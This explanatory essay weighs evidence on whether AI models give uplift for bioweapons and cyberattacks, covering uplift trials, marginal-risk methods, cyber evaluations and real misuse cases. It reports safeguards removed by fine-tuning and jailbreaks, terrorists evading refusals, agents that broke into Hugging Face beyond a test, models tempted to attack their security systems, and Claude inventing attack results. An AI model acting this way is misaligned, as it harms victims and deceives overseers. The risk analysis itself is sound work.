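In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) had 17 people spend one to three hours playing bioterrorists trying to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The players ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. They could search the web for papers, and they questioned two versions of Llama 2, then the largest language model with public parameters. Meta had trained one version to refuse dangerous requests, and outside developers had altered the other to answer them.

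Participants had to say outright that they intended to kill people. The safeguards of 2023 could be expected to catch only blatant requests, so this rule simulated future safeguards that would catch nearly every dangerous one. Meta's version of the model refused almost every time, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. No participant collected enough information to obtain the virus, though one came very close. The researchers found that the altered model could supply what participants had missed when asked the right questions.

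Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the safeguards were at release. They proposed making developers who publish weights liable for any resulting catastrophes and requiring them to carry insurance.

The study's point about safeguards doesn't depend on a comparison group. Altering Llama 2 cost about $200, while renting the computers to train it from scratch would have cost an estimated $3 million to $6 million. To support its point about danger, though, the study needed a group that worked with only a search engine. It had none, so it doesn't show that Llama 2 gave anyone an advantage.

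A blogger who writes as 1a3orn made a broader case against this kind of research in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a post that a number of AI researchers shared, according to Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. 1a3orn checked the biological evidence behind a policy paper on open models. Apart from statements by AI companies whose data outsiders couldn't see, it came down to a single earlier experiment without a control group. 1a3orn thought Gopal and colleagues' new paper was also "more advocacy than science", and set two conditions that evidence against open models should meet:

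- **Substitution:** the model provides information that people can't easily get elsewhere.
- **Blocker:** the lack of that information is a significant part of what stops people from making a weapon.

The first condition is hard to dispute. People who spend an afternoon with a chatbot that answers freely will collect alarming information whether or not a search engine would have worked equally well. The likelihood ratio of that result is therefore close to 1.

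Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the objection. Without claiming that the information was unobtainable elsewhere, they argued that chatbots make it quicker to find and easier to understand, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. That is plausible, and it would raise both the number of attempts and their chance of success. But the study did not measure the difference between a chatbot and a search engine, on which this argument depends. One of the researchers later agreed that the study would have been more rigorous with a search-engine group and did not establish a significant risk from existing open models, but still expected future ones to be dangerous.

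The blocker condition is right when nearly everyone who can get past the material obstacles already has the knowledge, because a chatbot then mainly helps people who would fail anyway. 1a3orn defends the condition for a different reason, comparing bioweapons with atomic bombs, where the main obstacle is getting refined uranium, not knowing the physics. 1a3orn argues that if knowledge makes up 0.1% of the difficulty, a chatbot can remove only that 0.1%. This treats the difficulty of an attack as a sum, but the chances of completing each step multiply, so help with one step can matter a great deal however hard the others are.

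### The six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the complaint about missing comparisons into a general method. The method comes from computer security, where analysts begin by specifying an attacker and a method of attack. The table lists its six steps and the paper's assessment of how well Gopal and colleagues covered each.

| Step | What an analyst has to establish | Gopal and colleagues |
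|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Covered |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this harm happens, or could happen, without open models | Missing |
| 3. Existing defences | What already stops it, such as controls on materials | Partly covered |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add to existing tools, given those defences | Missing |
| 5. Ease of defence | How well new or improved defences could offset the addition | Missing |
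| 6. Assumptions | What the conclusion depends on, including how models will improve | Missing |

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but that it isn't enough by itself to show that open models make society less safe.

Marginal-risk analysis sometimes counts against openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged in early 2024 that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models had made such pictures much easier for non-experts to produce than photo-editing software had, victims had already come forward, and good defences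 were hard to find.

The result of step 4 depends heavily on the comparison chosen. Suppose novices complete some dangerous task 5% of the time with the internet, 10% with the best open model already available, and 12% with a new open model. If the company instead offered the new model only behind good filters, they would complete it 6% of the time. Releasing the new model openly then makes success 1.2 times as common as with existing open models, twice as common as with the filtered version, and 2.4 times as common as with the internet. All three ratios are correct, but a developer that wants to publish the model will naturally prefer the first because it is the smallest.

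Kapoor and colleagues allow any of these baselines but warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe. Their warning was strong when jailbreaks were easy everywhere. It is now weaker for the best-protected hosted models, two of which withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks in 2026. As hosted safeguards improve, releasing the weights of an equally capable model adds more to what an attacker can get.

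### OpenAI's worst-case test and RAND's 2026 study

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it compared them with two baselines: its own o3 model and other open models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it at biology and hacking tasks, since an attacker might do the same. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available.

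This is a much better test than examining an open model only as its developer releases it, because attackers can modify the model. But it only compared models with one another, so it doesn't measure uplift. o3 was also a lenient standard for biology. It had outscored most specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a weaker model could still contain a great deal of biological knowledge.

A 2026 RAND study found that the gap between open and hosted models had become small. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, said in an interview that her team had tested "a few" open-weight models and found them quite comparable to the leading hosted ones. She said removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", and within reach of many capable actors. She did not name the models or give a price.

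She drew limited conclusions, because getting information out of a model is only one small step towards an attack. Testing all the steps together is very hard, so researchers test only some of them. The study is therefore good evidence that refusals offer little protection once a model's weights are public, but it doesn't show how much the model's help would advance an attack.

Developers might eventually build safeguards that survive tampering, but Guerra doubted that they would ever fully succeed. Her team recommends four layers of defence: limits on access to dangerous information, screening of DNA and RNA orders, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond to an attack and trace it. When a capable model is already public, limits on access are the weakest layer, and defence depends mostly on the other three.

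### Beam and Kimi K3

In November 2026 the American company Reflection reported on Beam, its first open-weight model. It rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning that the model neither shifts the balance between attackers and defenders nor expands the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". The rating therefore describes Beam's marginal risk compared with other open models.

The company supported it with a trial of 20 people who had no science background and no more than an undergraduate education. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, with help only from the assigned model. A specialist scored the plans on 14 points, giving extra credit for getting further through the sequence.

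| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Average without Kimi K3's top scorer | 0.4 | 1.1 |

A single Kimi K3 user scored 56, which accounts for nearly all of the gap. Only three people in the trial scored anything. If the models were equally helpful, there would be a 50% chance that at least two of those three were Kimi K3 users, so the trial provides hardly any evidence that Beam is the safer model. Reflection acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant, and that the trial was also limited because it covered one pathogen and involved no laboratory work.

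Reflection concluded instead that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial had no internet-only group, so it did not measure uplift. Still, scores could not go below zero, so a model whose users averaged 0.4 cannot have raised the average by more than that. But participants could not use a search engine alongside the model, as a real attacker would, and the two together might work better than either alone.

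The person who scored 56 also deserves more attention than an outlier usually gets, because catastrophic misuse would probably come from someone unusually able or persistent. Even if one Beam user in ten could do as well, a group of ten would include no such person 35% of the time. However, a score of 56 doesn't mean the plan was more than half workable, because the experts deliberately left several key requirements out of the scoring to avoid publishing a guide.

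Reflection also tested Beam and 12 other open models on written biology questions. The last column gives the score that SecureBio or Reflection used to represent human experts.

| Test | Beam | Beam's rank among 13 open models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 8th | 33% |
| Advanced biological research problems | 37.9% | 8th | 14% |
| Virology (text questions only) | 52% | Joint 3rd | 21.1% |
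| Human pathogens | 61% | 1st | 31% |

These results fit Reflection's statement that Beam falls "within the existing field", but that statement leaves out how the field compares with human experts. On the human pathogens test, all 13 models beat the expert score by at least 17 percentage points. The same results may therefore alarm a reader who compares Beam with human experts, even though a reader who compares it with its rivals will see nothing new.

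The models differed more in how often they refused than in what they knew. Beam refused 64.6% of 398 high-risk biological requests. Only Meta's Muse Glimmer refused more (77.1%), gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3%, and none of the other ten models refused more than 35.9%. An attacker could therefore get answers from most of these models without altering them, although the test did not check whether the answers were correct. Beam's higher refusal rate may deter people who don't know how to alter a model, but it doesn't stop people who can, or those who download one of the other ten.

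### How small steps add up

Beam placed first on the pathogen test by 0.3 percentage points. A lead that small is probably noise, and no sensible rule would block a release because of it. But small, genuine advances can add up to a large one. Suppose ten open models are released one after another, and each makes novices' success at a dangerous task 1.2 times as common as the model before it. Each developer can say that its model adds little, but the tenth model makes success about 6.2 times (1.2^10) as common as it was before the first.

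Uplift trials make the problem worse because they detect large differences much more easily than small ones. The table shows roughly how many people each group would need for a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The baseline is the 6.6% success rate of the internet group in Active Site's trial.

| Increase with each release | Total after ten releases | People per group to detect one release's effect | People per group to detect the total |
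|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 times | 1.6 times | 100,000 | 790 |
| 1.1 times | 2.6 times | 25,000 | 160 |
| 1.2 times | 6.2 times | 6,600 | 22 |

No developer could run a trial with 6,600 people in each group, so if each new model is compared only with its immediate predecessor, each trial will probably return a null result while the total grows sixfold. A comparison with the original baseline would detect the same growth with about two dozen people in each group.

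Defenders of marginal risk reply, with good reason, that a developer deciding whether to publish should ask what its decision will change. If Kimi K3 is already on thousands of computers, withholding Beam would not remove it from any of them and would only deprive researchers and companies of a useful model. The accumulated danger may be real, but the tenth developer can't undo the first nine releases, and blaming that developer for all of them would repeat the mistake of ignoring what already exists. Defences can also improve in the meantime, which is why Kapoor and colleagues include them in their fifth step.

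This reply is convincing when a new model adds no risk, but much less so when the model raises the risk by a fifth. In the example, each of the ten developers multiplies the risk by 1.2, and together these factors give the total increase, so honest marginal accounting captures all of the risk. Some of it is missed only when each developer dismisses its own factor of 1.2 as immaterial and the next developer resets the baseline to 1.

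The reply also treats other developers' behaviour as fixed. Reflection's top rating for cyberattacks, "Critical", requires a decisive contribution that would not have been possible with an already released open model or with a leading model that lacks robust safeguards. Under such a rule, one careless release makes later releases of equally capable models acceptable. A developer that publishes first changes what its competitors can justify, so an estimate of the consequences of its decision should include that effect. The size of the effect depends on whether the competitors would have published anyway, which nobody can measure directly.

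A mistake is harder to correct with an open model, because the developer can't tighten its safeguards after release. People may also find ways to make the model more capable later, so a comparison made at release can understate how much risk it adds.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise warns that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm could follow, and says that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. It proposes explicit triggers for further evaluation when a model's abilities or risks change. These triggers would catch gradual increases only if developers measured change from a fixed starting point.

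A developer assessing marginal risk can compare its model both with the latest rival, to decide whether withholding its own model would help, and with the internet alone, to find out how much danger has built up. In a trial the size of Reflection's, the second comparison would have required about ten more volunteers.

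## Cyberattacks and the record of actual misuse

A test of an AI model is useful only if it helps predict what real attackers will do. Cybersecurity is the best field for checking whether tests do this, because testers can let a model carry out an entire attack on a practice network, and criminals and spies attack real networks every day. Biology has no equivalent, because "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon", as Steph Guerra of RAND said in *Artificial intelligence*, a 2026 Financial Times article in The Irish Times.

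Actual misuse has so far matched the test findings that models could automate much of a break-in and that determined users could get around safeguards. The record contains much less information about how much harm has followed, and none of the known cases comes close to a catastrophe.

### A 32-step attack with nobody defending

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

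A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. Some of the results come from a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves systems that run industrial equipment.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No completion reported |
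| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence by itself. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much about 18% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, makes a real improvement more likely.

A small improvement in a model's success rate at each step can greatly raise its chance of completing an attack this long. If every step were equally hard, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish three times in ten, and a 98.4% chance to finish six times in ten.

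The simulation leaves out most of a real company's protections. It has no defenders watching the network and no defensive software, and it doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the models access to the network and told them to attack it. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. It said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

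Even modest defences could greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step. An attacker would then get through all 32 steps undetected 19% of the time (0.95³²), and the newer Mythos Preview's success rate would fall from 60% to about 12%. But someone who could attack 20 such networks would still have a 92% chance of taking over at least one. That is good enough for a ransomware gang, which can extort whichever company it breaks into. It is less useful to someone who wants to shut down a particular power grid and can't switch to an easier target.

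AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The newest figures are uncertain because only six of the test's tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can't measure how much further the model's abilities go.

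This helps explain why people disagreed about whether Mythos Preview's abilities were overhyped. Epoch AI found that some were talking about different versions of the model. Others relied on benchmarks where Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum, which made the two look more alike than they were.

### OpenAI's "Critical" designation

AISI's simulations use networks with known weaknesses. OpenAI tested its Astra model on real, well-protected software, and on 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra and confirmed the rating in its *Safety overview* (2026).

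OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the threshold. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers were in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating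 system.

This is a different kind of finding from the biological designations of 2025, which companies made because they could not rule out a danger. In August, OpenAI had likewise written that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. After three more weeks of testing, it could say that the model had the ability. A similar finding in biology would require what Jasper Götting of SecureBio described to The Irish Times as "costly and slow wet-lab experiments".

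The designation does not by itself show that a model could cause a catastrophe. The published examples mostly support the first condition, and they cover only a browser and an operating system, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's claim that the ability extends to "many" critical systems. *FrontierCyber*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, explains why finding a flaw is only part of an attack. The target organisation may not run the faulty code, the attacker may have no way to reach it, or the flaw may not lead to anything worth stealing or damaging.

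Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws first and fix them, and AISI reports that they have made significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. Whether this outweighs the help to attackers depends largely on how quickly organisations install the fixes, which no test of a model can measure.

OpenAI at first limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring to catch misuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the extra protection can interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

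### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025, five months before Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulation, Anthropic reported that spies had already used its programming tool, Claude Code, to run most of a hacking campaign. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six important decisions per campaign.

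Several security specialists were sceptical. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical traces of the attack, such as network addresses, that others could look for in their own systems. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else does. Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work.

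Even if the 80% to 90% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much Claude helped. If a shortage of labour limited the group, handing over 90% of the work would let the same people run up to ten times as many attacks, but they would gain much less if the hard part was the few decisions that people still made. The group might also have broken into the same organisations without AI, since state hackers have carried out such break-ins for decades. Of the four factors in Murray and colleagues' risk model, a tool like this most plausibly raises the number of attempts, which neither a simulation nor a jailbreak test measures.

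The campaign is a reason not to use AISI's simulation to rule out risk. A model that can't complete an attack alone may still help a skilled person who takes over when it gets stuck. Anthropic says less skilled people have benefited too. In August 2025, it described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

Both cases came to light because Anthropic hosts its models and can see what its users do. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no such record, so published cases probably understate the misuse of open models. This gap will matter more if open models keep catching up. In July 2026 AISI reported that open models were closer to the leading models on its cyber tests than in 2025, when they had trailed by six to ten months. It cautioned that this does not show whether they will match the more recent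 jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to exploit software flaws, and they went beyond the test. No spy or criminal had asked them to attack the company. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. It thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

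The Hugging Face breach was not misuse, because nobody wanted the company attacked. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the breach and Astra's cyber ability as separate developments, and Astra took no part in the attack. The two are evidence for different things, although news coverage often groups them together as signs that AI is becoming dangerous, which is reasonable as a general worry.

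The breach is useful evidence about catastrophic misuse because it shows that models could break into a real company's systems, which a simulated network cannot show. It provides almost no evidence of how many people want to cause mass harm, or of whether they could get past a product's safeguards. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack.

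The two problems also need different solutions. After the breach, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. The strength of Astra's result depends on the number of cases, since a model that misbehaved 1% of the time would still have a 5% chance of a clean record over 300 tests. Training a model to stay within its instructions also doesn't stop someone from instructing it to attack a hospital. Preventing that requires refusals, filters and account rules.

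### What ChatGPT's users asked about

The record on biological and chemical weapons consists mainly of conversations. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that OpenAI had identified hundreds of users who asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, starting in the summer of 2025. Most of the questions were about poisons. Specialists who later reviewed the conversations judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", and some were simple enough for a high school student to follow.

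OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it reports such cases when it considers them credible threats. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* notes that American law does not require it to report them.

Jailbreak tests such as Cisco's had given good reason to expect these answers. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI's own testing had reportedly shown by 2024 that persistent questioning could get ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological advice. The Journal found that people outside the companies were asking such questions too.

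They don't show how many of these people were dangerous. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even 900 people would be a few in every million. Some were probably curious, writing fiction or testing the chatbot. Realitatea's *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, a Romanian account of the investigation, reports that people also asked Claude, Gemini and Grok similar questions, and that the Journal could not tell whether these were real attempts to make weapons or tests of the chatbots' limits. It also describes a ChatGPT user who asked how to make a poison and then apparently mentioned wanting to kill their parents. That would be a grave threat to two people, but it isn't evidence of a plan for mass murder.

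The count could also be too low. It includes only people whom OpenAI noticed, and a careful attacker would avoid stating a purpose or would spread questions over several accounts. Counting suspicious conversations therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on the number of people seriously planning an attack. Banning users protects the product, but a better estimate would require someone to investigate a sample of them and find out what they intended and whether they had taken any practical steps.

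The investigation doesn't measure uplift either, because nobody compared what these users could do with and without ChatGPT. The Decoder calls it an open question whether chatbots create a new risk or only make public information easier to find.

### Boko Haram's AI units

There is much less doubt about the intentions of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist movement whose insurgency has killed tens of thousands of people. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members for a study published in July 2026. They told her that both main factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons and review operations afterwards.

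HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that foreign jihadists trained selected commanders and supplied laptops and help with accounts. Both factions set up special units to question the chatbots, and lower-ranking fighters passed their questions up to these units. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, the units had between 5 and 20 people. When a chatbot refused to help, trained members found a way around the refusal or tried another chatbot.

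Risk estimates that assume a lone beginner don't account for groups, such as a unit of 20 people who can share the work of finding a jailbreak and then all use it. In a test reported by ASIS International, Tech Against Terrorism gave AI models prompts from real terrorism cases, and the models refused 57% of them.

The former members believed that AI had made them more effective. One said that the group had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. Others described more powerful explosives. But Juelich did not measure how much the group improved and does not claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Premium Times, a Nigerian newspaper, reviewed the 93-page study and noted in *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* that it contains no records from the AI companies or forensic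 evidence. Juelich acknowledged that she could not independently confirm several of the claims.

Former members could describe events accurately and still be wrong about the cause. An armed group that reviews its failures will usually improve, and it will credit some of the improvement to whatever tool it used for the review. In one example from the study, fighters reportedly used a chatbot to learn how to jump motorcycles over the trenches around military bases. Pearl comments that a good motocross book would probably have helped too. That may be true, but the fighters apparently got the idea from a chatbot.

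The group's use of AI was conventional, although some former members said they were open to weapons that could cause mass casualties. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* that AI was mostly a "force multiplier" and less likely to lead to new types of attack. Most of the use Juelich documented dates from 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved a great deal since then. Her study does not cover the latest safeguards, so it cannot test that claim.

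It is also hard to tell how far the practice has spread. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) cites a review by Broekaert and Webber that found a significant increase during 2025 in terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools. Some increase was to be expected even if AI gave plotters no advantage, because if twice as many people use chatbots, roughly twice as many plotters will too. An increase in the total number of plots, or in the share that succeed, would be more worrying.

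### How little ten quiet years would show

No one is known to have used AI to cause a catastrophe, even though people have had access to capable chatbots for almost four years. This is weaker evidence than it may seem to a sceptic, because catastrophes would be rare even if the more worried experts were right. A few years without one is too short a period to show whether their estimates or more optimistic ones are more accurate.

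In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the estimated annual risk of a major epidemic caused by people was 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable AI. If the true risk is 1.5%, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 0.985¹⁰, or 86%. If it is 0.3%, the chance is 0.997¹⁰, or 97%. Ten years without one would thus have a likelihood ratio of 0.86/0.97, or about 0.89, for the higher estimate over the lower. The table shows the effect on someone who initially thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right.

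| Years without an epidemic | Chance if the annual risk is 1.5% | Chance if it is 0.3% | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the 1.5% figure, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 99.7% | 0.99 | 49.7% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 98.8% | 0.95 | 48.8% |
| 10 | 86.0% | 97.0% | 0.89 | 47.0% |
| 50 | 47.0% | 86.1% | 0.55 | 35.3% |
| 100 | 22.1% | 74.0% | 0.30 | 23.0% |

About 57 years without an epidemic caused by people would halve the odds that the higher figure is correct, while a single such epidemic would multiply those odds by about five.

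The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, so it gives too much weight to the years without a catastrophe. If better models raised the risk from 0.3% to 1.5% only in the tenth year, the first nine years would be no evidence about the higher figure, and the likelihood ratio for the whole decade would be 0.99. Years in which people had only the chatbots of 2023 are therefore very weak evidence about the danger from the models of 2026.

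A quiet record is much stronger evidence against higher forecasts of risk. If someone had put the annual risk at 20%, ten quiet years would cut the odds favoring that figure over 0.3% by a factor of nine. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, told The Irish Times that he expected a sudden jump in AI's biological abilities and "potentially" a bioweapon incident affecting a whole society within a year. He gave no probability. A year without such an incident would halve the odds that a 50% forecast was right, but would barely change the odds for a 1.5% forecast.

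Failed attacks would provide more evidence than epidemics, because there should be more of them. Righetti estimated that one attack in five would grow into an epidemic. On that assumption, an annual epidemic risk of 1.5% implies a 7.5% chance of an attack each year, and a risk of 0.3% implies a 1.5% chance. Ten years without any attack would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.53, which is much stronger evidence for the lower risk than the 0.89 for ten years without an epidemic. But this works only if someone detects the failed attacks, and an attack that never infects anyone may go unnoticed.

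## Why the findings differ and what would tell the two readings apart

The findings differ partly because the studies measured different things. A model can outscore virologists on an exam in the same year that beginners who use it fail to produce a virus. The table compares the main cases. "Unreleased" means the model was not generally available at the time.

| Study | What it measured | Participants | Comparison | Safeguards | Rule for a finding | Result |
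|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Attack plans | 12 teams of researchers | Internet only | On | p below 0.05 | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Written answers on attack steps | 50 experts, 50 students | Internet only | Off for experts, on for students | p below a corrected threshold | No significant difference |
| Virology test of o3, 2025 | Laboratory troubleshooting questions | None | Virologists | Not tested | None | 44% against 22% |
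| Anthropic, Opus 4, 2025 | Plans to acquire a weapon | 8 to 10 people per group | Internet only | Off | Ratio limits of 2.8 and 5 | 2.53 times the score |
| Active Site, 2025 | Laboratory work | 153 novices | Internet only | Off | One preregistered test | 5.2% against 6.6%, not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Biology questions | 57 novices | Internet only | On | 95% range that excludes no effect | 17% against 5% |
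| Amazon, 2026 | Attack plans | 527 people with some relevant courses | Internet only | Unreleased | Corrected significance and a gain of 10% of the scale | Uplift for radiological weapons only |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, 2026 | Virology protocols | Biologists with doctorates | Internet only, older model | Unreleased | 1.8 critical failures or fewer | 4.3 failures, against 6.6 with the older model |
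| FAR.AI, 2026 | Breaking safeguards | None | Four models | On | Answers to over three quarters of requests | 448 working attacks on one model, none on two |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | A 32-step network attack | None | Earlier models | Not tested | All steps completed | 6 of 10 attempts |

### What goes with alarm and what with reassurance

The results vary most closely with the kind of task. The clearest gains came on written questions and plans, while the one large trial of laboratory work found no significant gain. The results also depend on what the model is compared with. The virology test compared models with human experts, which produces a striking result but doesn't show how far a person could get with a search engine. OpenAI's 2024 trial and Amazon's both corrected for multiple comparisons, which makes significant results less likely, and both found little that was statistically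 significant.

Safeguards don't explain why the findings differ. Active Site's volunteers had models with the filters off and did no better than the internet group, while Zhang and colleagues' novices had models with safeguards on and more than tripled their accuracy. The age of the models explains only part of the difference. Both null results of 2024 came from 2023 models, but Amazon also found no material uplift for biological weapons with a much newer model.

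Seven trials with human participants are too few to show which differences in design caused which results. Even if trials varied in only five ways, with two options for each, most of the 32 possible designs would still be untried. The trials also differ in several ways at once. RAND's teams had older models and met more refusals than Anthropic's participants did, so either difference could explain why RAND found no gain and Anthropic found a large one.

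Chance also explains some of the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public uplift evaluations up to late 2025. Two reported a statistically significant gain, both Anthropic trials about plans to acquire a biological weapon, and only OpenAI released its data. In Anthropic's first trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an uplift ratio of 2.1. In its report on Opus 4, Anthropic gave the older model a ratio of 1.5 on the same kind of task, which was not significant. Other details of the trials may have differed, but that drop of 0.6 is more than twice the gap between Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 and Anthropic's limit of 2.8, so one small trial is a poor way to tell whether a model exceeds the limit.

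### Where each side goes too far

A test score depends heavily on the format of the test, even when it is used only to measure the model. People who find the evidence alarming often go further and treat it as a measure of what someone could do with the model. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined developers' public reports on three leading models in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* In OpenAI's report, o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, exactly the same as its predecessor, o1. OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a clear improvement.

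Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared it only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the others. They acknowledge that the virology comparison favors Gemini because it took an easier format of the test than the experts did.

Test scores can also understate a danger. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a growing gap between what tests can show about models and what the models can do in practice. It attributes the gap partly to biology, where data are uncertain, conditions vary and much laboratory skill is tacit.

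Most tests also concentrate on the early stages of an attack, where information is the main obstacle. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and find that researchers have no agreed AI tests for the later ones with the greatest potential consequences. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of an attack is less well understood than the laboratory side. A virology exam can't show whether those stages contain barriers that no chatbot can lower or are where chatbots help most.

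The reverse mistake is to read "no significant difference" as "no difference". Vaccaro and colleagues instead recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers first set the largest benefit they would tolerate, then test whether the data rule out anything larger.

Whether Active Site's trial is good evidence of safety depends on that limit. Its pooled estimate put the chance of completing the core sequence with models at between 0.69 and 2.35 times the chance without them. That is good evidence of safety if the limit is a fivefold benefit, but not if it is a doubling, because the range extends beyond 2.

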